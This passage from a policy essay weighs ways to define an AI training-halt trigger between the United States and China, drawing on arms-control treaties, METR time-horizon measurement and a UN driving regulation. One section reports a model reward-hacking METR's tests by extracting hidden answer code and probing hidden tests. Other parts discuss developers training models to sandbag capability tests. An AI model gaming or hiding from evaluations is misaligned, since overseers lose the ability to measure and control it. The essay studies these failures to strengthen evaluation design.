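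Weapon designers can't predict yields exactly, so the treaty's two parties also agreed to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as grounds for consultation and not as violations. An AI agreement might need a similar allowance for chance, although it would be harder to justify if a single system above the mark could be dangerous.

### The SS-25 and the SS-13

SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force, led to a dispute about a baseline. The treaty let each side develop one new type of light intercontinental missile and otherwise only modify existing types, so the negotiators had to define when a modified missile became a new type. They agreed that it did if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and related equipment it can deliver) differed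 by more than 5% from that of a type flight-tested by 1 May 1979.

The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new type and described another missile, the SS-25, as a modernised version of the 1960s-era SS-13. The Reagan administration told Congress that the SS-25 was a second new type because its throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had got the SS-13's throw-weight wrong.

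So the argument was largely about the old missile. SALT II contained an agreed count of each side's launchers but no agreed dimensions for their missiles, and the Americans complained that Soviet encryption of flight-test data made the new missile difficult to measure. The negotiators had defined the baseline by date without recording its measurements. A treaty that referred to "expert virologists as of 2026" but didn't include their test results would have the same gap.

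The START treaty of 1991 filled this gap with a database of technical characteristics for each existing type of missile, including throw-weight. It listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types. Each side exhibited missiles so that the other could confirm the figures. The parties also generally banned the encryption of flight-test data and exchanged recordings after each flight. The treaty redefined a "new type" of missile, using larger margins than before for most characteristics, such as 10% for launch-weight. An increase in throw-weight made a missile a new type only if it was at least 21% and the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5%.

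The database gave throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. SALT II would have allowed the SS-25 at most 630 kilograms, 5% more than the SS-13. The two treaties didn't measure throw-weight exactly the same way, but the SS-25's figure was 67% higher than the SS-13's, which suggests that the American complaint had merit.

The disputes over the 150-kiloton limit and the SS-25 both became manageable once the parties had taken measurements together and agreed on the data. For a baseline, that meant replacing "the existing missile" with a list of figures. If drafters did the same with human experts, they would have a pinned baseline, which works much like a fixed score. These cases don't prove that fixed numbers cause fewer disputes, since the 150-kiloton limit was in dispute for longer than the SS-25.

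### A contract that depended on AGI

A commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, whose interests were partly opposed, is a more recent case. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

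This was a human-relative trigger for ending a licence, and the party that stood to gain from it also decided whether it had been met. The definition didn't include a test, a human comparison group or a year. "Most economically valuable work" could be measured by number of jobs or by wages, and it could include or exclude physical work. The list of valuable jobs will also change as AI takes some of them over.

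In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors were entitled. Profits are easier to check than a comparison between a machine and humanity, though "could generate" leaves room for argument. But profit is a poor measure of capability. A modest system might reach the figure if it sold well, and the definition might miss a dangerous system that its owner never sold.

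When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal in October 2025, they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But it would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue only until the panel confirmed AGI, so the verdict could still have been worth a great deal of money.

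OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence, which is no longer exclusive, still runs until 2032. The companies replaced a condition about what AI could do with dates and a sum of money. They had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable. But it is some evidence, because even two companies with good lawyers and a continuing partnership chose terms that didn't require them to recognise AGI. A halt trigger can't avoid the problem by using dates, because a date doesn't measure how dangerous a system is.

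### What happens when friendly institutes test together?

National AI institutes have tried testing the same models through an international network that includes the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore but not China. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that apparently small differences in method could affect the results, and they had to specify the procedure in detail to reproduce one another's scores.

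In a larger exercise in 2025, institutes tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and results varied by language and type of harm. The institutes used a language model to grade the answers, and human graders sometimes disagreed with it. In a later exercise on AI agents, the testers also had to agree on settings such as the number of attempts.

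The institutes ran these exercises to improve their methods, with no halt at stake. Differences that partners can treat as a technical problem would look like cheating to a suspicious government. If a model scored 42% in English and 37% in Mandarin, it would meet a 40% trigger only on the English test. The obvious rule is to count the highest score in any agreed language, because a dangerous user can also choose the language.

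### Would a compute limit be easier?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, avoids capability scores altogether when it limits training. A developer can estimate the computing needed for a standard language model from a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text from which a model learns. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ operations to train, which is the limit in the draft. This limit has a large advantage over both forms of capability trigger because the developer knows the number of operations before training begins, so nobody has to build a dangerous system to find out that it is dangerous.

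Large training runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. An article in War on the Rocks mentions data centres and their power supplies, which a treaty could require to log their use. Chips might also be able to provide cryptographic proof of how they were used without revealing the training method. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors could mostly ignore smaller clusters.

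States could still dispute whether the total should include failed runs, later reinforcement learning and the computing that another model used to produce training data. A developer could also split a run between companies or countries. Chinese companies have trained models on American chips rented in South-East Asian data centres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, and the United States has recently tightened its restrictions on the practice. A treaty would have to specify whether such a run counted as China's, the host country's or both.

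Monitoring computing would expose secrets too. The same data centre may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. The War on the Rocks article warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, especially once better AI systems can analyse the stored data. It therefore proposes that monitors collect only the data they need to establish compliance, and that the inspected side be able to confirm what they collected. It concedes that whether anyone can do this against a hostile state is still conjecture.

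The strongest objection to a compute limit is that it tracks capability only loosely, and more loosely every year. If methods become three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, then in three years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A developer could then build a much more capable system without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition revise the limit and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. But research ideas are much harder to detect than data centres, and each revision would reopen the negotiation.

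| | Human-relative trigger, experts retested | Fixed-score trigger, test frozen | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can both sides compute the same answer? | only with the same experts and conditions | yes, if both run the same package | yes, once they agree which operations count |
| Can one side shift it? | by choosing the experts, or as with a fixed score | by leaking questions or training the model to fail | by hiding or splitting a run |
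| Does it expose secrets? | the questions, the model and the experts | the questions and the model | how data centres are used |
| Is it known in time? | often months after the model exists | days or weeks after the model exists | before training starts |
| Does it still mean danger years later? | changes as the experts change | only if the score matched a real danger and elicitation keeps up | less each year as methods improve |

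On these criteria, a fixed score is harder to dispute than a human baseline that the parties keep remeasuring. A compute limit is harder to dispute than either, but it is the weakest indicator of what a system can do.

### Where do the United States and China stand?

The two governments are not yet negotiating over any of these options, at least in public. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that they held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month they announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which don't even use the same name for the technology. Washington used "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and Beijing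 used "AI".

An incident channel responds to something that has already happened, whereas a halt trigger responds to what a system could do. The term "incident" also needs defining. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

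Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November with disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump said afterwards that both men saw at least minimal safeguards as a good thing. When asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). On the same trip, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

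The meeting produced one substantive understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

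The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help them agree on a test harness or a set of questions, though agreeing to stop training would be a much bigger step. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article in 财新网, that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

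As of 4 December, no public report seems to have confirmed that the round took place, and neither government has publicly defined a capability that would oblige it to halt training. Relations had also worsened by then. Washington warned American companies about the growing risks of operating in China, and Beijing called the new limits on renting chips abroad "economic coercion", WPXI reported. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December during the G20 summit in Miami. Chan, the Brookings analyst, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

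## Can one trigger use both reference points?

If the United States and China negotiate a halt trigger, they could combine expert baselines and fixed scores in several ways, each of which would remove some disputes and add others. They could test experts once and write the result into the treaty, or measure AI systems in hours of human work. They could replace the expert with a formula, as a UN regulation on automated driving does. Or they could use a cheap fixed-score test to decide when to call in a more expensive expert panel.

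### One panel, one number

Suppose two states each have a panel of 20 virologists answer the same questions, and state A's panel averages 22% while state B's averages 28%. A new model that scores 25% would outperform state A's experts but not state B's.

The obvious compromise is to pool the panels. All 40 virologists average 25%, which is exactly the model's score, so the outcome depends on whether the treaty's wording is "matches" or "beats". Panel size matters too. If A had tested 30 people and B 10, with the same averages, the pooled average would be 23.5% and the model would beat it. With the sizes reversed, it would be 26.5% and the model would fall short. Unless the parties gave each panel equal weight, a state could change the pooled average by testing more people.

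Pooling also doesn't explain why the panels differed. If scores within each panel have a standard deviation of 10 points, two equally good groups of 20 would differ by six points or more only about 6% of the time. Something other than chance, such as recruitment or translation, is probably responsible. It would be better for the two states to choose all the panel members together and test them under the same conditions, which would remove some of these causes instead of averaging over them.

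The parties could then freeze the result by writing "25%" into the treaty. Like any pinned baseline, this figure would keep its sampling error. With a sample of 40 people, the experts' true average could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 28%.

To be cautious, the parties could set the mark a few points lower, at 20%. How many more false alarms this would cause depends on how reliable a single test result is. Suppose danger actually begins at 25%, and a model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what a 100-question test would give. Halting a model whose true level is 22% would then be a false alarm, and letting one whose true level is 28% continue would be a missed case.

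| Mark | Origin | Chance of halting the 22% model | Chance of missing the 28% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | state B's panel | 7% | 50% |
| 25% | pooled panels, frozen | 23% | 23% |
| 22% | state A's panel | 50% | 7% |
| 20% | pooled, frozen, five-point margin | 69% | 2% |

The margin nearly eliminates missed cases, but it triples the false alarms. Whether it is worth using depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and the two governments may well disagree. A longer test would help both governments. With 400 questions, the standard deviation would fall to about 2 points, and a mark of 25% would reduce the rates of missed cases and false alarms to only 7% each.

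The parties also need a rule for how many times to test a model. If testers examine the harmless model at three checkpoints, and the errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of reaching the 25% mark at least once. The dangerous model has about a 1% chance of staying below the mark all three times. Repeated testing therefore has much the same effect as lowering the mark, unless the parties average the results.

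Like other fixed scores, the 25% can't simply be reused on a new test once the old one leaks or saturates. A unit that worked across tests would be more convenient.

### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon uses such a unit. It is the length of task that an AI system would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length means the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

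METR starts with a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, for example, the length is 4 hours (√(2 × 8)). The AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

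chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

When the task length equals the time horizon, the chance of success is 50%, so METR reads the horizon off the point where the curve crosses 50%. The slope determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1 would succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks.

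These are averages over many tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A treaty could require training to stop when a system's 50% time horizon reaches, say, 10 hours. Human performance would define the scale, but the threshold would be fixed. If the parties needed new tasks, they could time people on them and keep the same 10-hour threshold. They would have to bar those people from using new AI tools, because if such tools halved everyone's working time, every retimed task would count as half as long and the same system's measured horizon would halve.

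Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR hasn't done much of it. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, but only five of those had measured human times and the rest had estimates. A later METR analysis of its own method found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 8 hours could take 2 hours or 32.

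When METR changed its tasks, it kept the same unit of measurement, but the results shifted even for models that hadn't changed. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A halt trigger set at three hours would have fired for GPT-5 because of the update. The update also moved the tests to different software, but METR attributes most of the changes in results to the tasks and to chance.

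In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty term had made them too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The same analysis showed that reasonable choices about which tasks to include and which curve to fit can also change the horizons substantially. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and fitting other curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Most of these alternative estimates were within METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

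A model's measured time horizon can fall when the model improves, which is a problem for a halt trigger. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which pushes the 50% point further out. If the trigger had been set at 10 hours, a developer could have escaped a halt by making its model more reliable at easy tasks. METR tried several ways around the problem, and of the curves it compared, the one that gives every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it. A treaty would therefore have to specify the curve as well as the tasks.

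The scale also has an upper limit because no task is longer than 30 hours, which helps explain why METR distrusts results above 16 hours. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

### When a model cheats

A further problem arose in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

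| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A halt trigger set at 24 hours would have fired under two of the treatments but not under the standard one.

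Counting cheating as failure is defensible, because stealing an answer doesn't show that the model could have done the work. But under a halt trigger, that rule would favor a developer that wants to continue, since cheating on long tasks would lower the model's score. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, but it had to rely on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend. The parties would probably do better to have the model repeat the affected tasks in a repaired environment, and to treat the result as unsettled until it has.

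METR also tested the model under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions and warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. Two rival states would need a tester whose findings neither could block.

### A human driver written as a formula

Dozens of governments have already agreed on a human standard and expressed it in numbers. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake a car on motorways without the driver's input. These systems must avoid any crash that a "competent and careful" human driver could have prevented. The regulation describes a simulated driver, so nobody tests a real one each time a manufacturer applies for approval. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

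The 2021 text, in a copy on the legal database Lexploria, gives the driver's characteristics and where most of them came from.

| What the simulated driver does | Figure | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a car cutting in | once its centre is over 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | Japanese research |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 seconds | Japanese research |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 seconds later | common data in Japan |
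| Reaches full braking | after another 0.6 seconds, at 0.774 g | American and Japanese experiments |
| Brakes harder once the other car is fully in front | 0.85 g | an earlier UN rule on emergency braking |

The simulated driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 20 km/h starts to move in front of it. The gap closes by 12.8 metres during the 1.15 seconds before the driver brakes, and by another 11.3 metres before the two speeds match. If the gap was more than about 24 metres when the other car left its usual position, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it.

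This standard is much easier to apply than "as good as a careful driver", because two authorities with the same data will get the same answer. But the experts who wrote it argued over the figures before agreeing on them. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* shows that in January 2020 Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in test, and associations of carmakers and their suppliers commented on the proposed braking thresholds.

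Later amendments to the regulation kept this driver model and added another. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's research centre, argued that the original driver models either did nothing or braked fully, whereas a defensive driver anticipates danger and slows down gently. It proposed a model that does the same, with the aim of setting a higher safety standard. The amended regulation, published by UNECE, the UN body responsible for it, includes this model and links to free software for running it. It keeps the original figures but omits the notes on where they came from. The annex offers both models as guidance and doesn't specify which prevails if their results differ.

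The two models disagree. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) applied both to 38 real near-crashes in the United States in which another car cut in. The original model braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 cases where it braked at all, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. The newer model braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, typically by 0.7 seconds, and never crashed. In the example above, a driver half a second quicker than the original model would need a gap of less than 19 metres instead of 24. The regulation's original model would therefore excuse some crashes that real people might avoid.

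The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model because the sample contained only near-crashes, so every human driver in it had avoided a crash. But crashes made up less than 0.5% of the events Olleja and colleagues drew from. They suspect that these drivers, two-thirds of whom were under 35, were no more careful than average. A model of a careful driver ought to have reacted sooner than these drivers did.

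A formula can therefore define what the standard requires without describing people accurately. That might be acceptable for a halt trigger, provided the threshold still corresponds to a danger. Writing the formula is the harder problem. A few delays and a braking force are enough to describe how a driver responds when another car cuts in, but nobody has a comparable description of how a virologist works out why an experiment failed. The nearest equivalent would be a list of tasks with a success rate and a time limit for each, which is a fixed score derived from human performance.

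Carmakers also want their systems to outperform the simulated driver, because that is how they get approval. The UN regulation has therefore never had to guard against manufacturers who make their systems brake badly on purpose. A developer facing a halt, however, would want its system to underperform.

### A cheap score, then a costly panel

The parties could use each reference point at a different stage. Reaching a fixed score would trigger an investigation, and a laboratory trial or expert panel would then determine whether to halt. Karnofsky suggests something similar for two of his tripwires. A model with strong persuasion abilities would prompt a more intensive review, and one with strong hacking abilities would prompt an assessment of whether it helped attackers more than defenders.

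In the example of the two virology panels, suppose the parties use the cautious 20% mark only to open investigations, and an investigation reaches the right answer 90% of the time. The harmless model then has a 69% chance of being investigated but only a 7% chance of being halted (0.69 × 0.10). The dangerous model has a 2% chance of not being investigated and about a 10% chance of being investigated and wrongly cleared, so it avoids a halt 12% of the time. Both error rates are well below the 23% that the single mark of 25% produced.

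However, these results depend on how accurate the investigation is. If it is right only 70% of the time, false alarms rise to 21% and missed cases to 32%. The single 25% mark would then miss fewer dangerous models at almost the same rate of false alarms, without the expense of an investigation. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make independent errors, but a developer that trained its model to hide an ability from the cheap test would probably try to hide it from the panel too.

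The arrangement brings back the human judgement that a fixed score was meant to avoid, and rivals would fight over that judgement. Suppose a panel has three members from each of two states, and they always vote with their governments. If training may continue unless a majority votes to halt it, either state can protect its own developers by voting as a bloc. If training must stop unless a majority clears the model, either state can likewise keep its rival's developers halted. The rule for ties therefore matters more than anything the panel is asked to measure. A seventh member from a third country would break ties, but the parties would then argue over whom to appoint.

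They would also have to decide what happens during the investigation. A trial like the one with novices takes eight weeks, and a developer that keeps training throughout may end up with a considerably stronger model. Pausing training is safer, but under the 20% mark it would hold up more than two-thirds of models like the harmless one for two months or more, and a rival that wanted to slow the developer down would have a reason to drag out the trial. It would help to set a deadline and end the pause if the panel hasn't found danger by then, but that would give the developer's own government a reason to delay. An intermediate rule might let the developer run and study the existing model but not train it further, and extend the deadline by any time the developer's side wastes.

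Models that stay below the first-stage score never reach the panel. To catch developers who deliberately keep scores down, each state could have the right to demand a few investigations a year without giving a reason. The panel could also examine some low-scoring models at random, so that the parties could estimate how many dangerous models the first stage misses.

### Who may reopen the number?

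All of these designs contain figures that will need changing, and the UN regulation shows how governments can change them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a special group of experts worked through the open questions in the 2022 amendments, including the lane-change requirements, a UN working party reviewed the text that May, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it in June. The amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The UN's treaty record lists at least three notices of amendments within about 18 months of the regulation taking effect.

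A vote can settle a disagreement about an amendment among 57 parties, but when there are only two, each has a veto. If the treaty says that the old number holds until both agree on a new one, whichever side prefers the old number can keep it by refusing to talk.

The parties could reduce the need for agreement by separating errors from policy. A joint technical group could correct a faulty question or a mistake in the calculation, and the correction would apply at once, even to a model already halted. METR's March correction is the kind of case the group would face. If a treaty had set the mark at 12 hours, a model measured at 14 hours would have been halted, and a 20% correction would have brought its measurement to 11.2 hours. Keeping it halted because of an admitted mistake would be hard to defend. The governments would decide whether 12 hours was the right mark, and a new mark wouldn't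 apply to a model that had already passed the old one. Otherwise, a state would ask for a revision whenever its model was halted.

A yearly review is probably frequent enough for the mark but too slow for the test, given how soon METR's enlarged set of tasks began to run out. The parties should prepare the next test while the current one still works, so that they can run the same stored models on both. They can't rely on a single conversion factor between the two tests, because METR's update raised one model's result and lowered another's. They would need to compare models close to the mark, since the trigger has to classify those.

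If the test questions leak, the parties can't wait for a review to respond, because the old mark is no longer reliable. Suspending the trigger would reward whoever leaked the questions. The parties could instead keep a sealed reserve test, with its mark already set, and switch to it as soon as either side shows that the questions have leaked. If the reserve leaks too, or if they can't agree on a successor test before a stated date, the treaty could fall back on a limit on training compute. A low limit would give a state that wants to keep training a reason to negotiate, while a high limit would give its rival a reason to do so.
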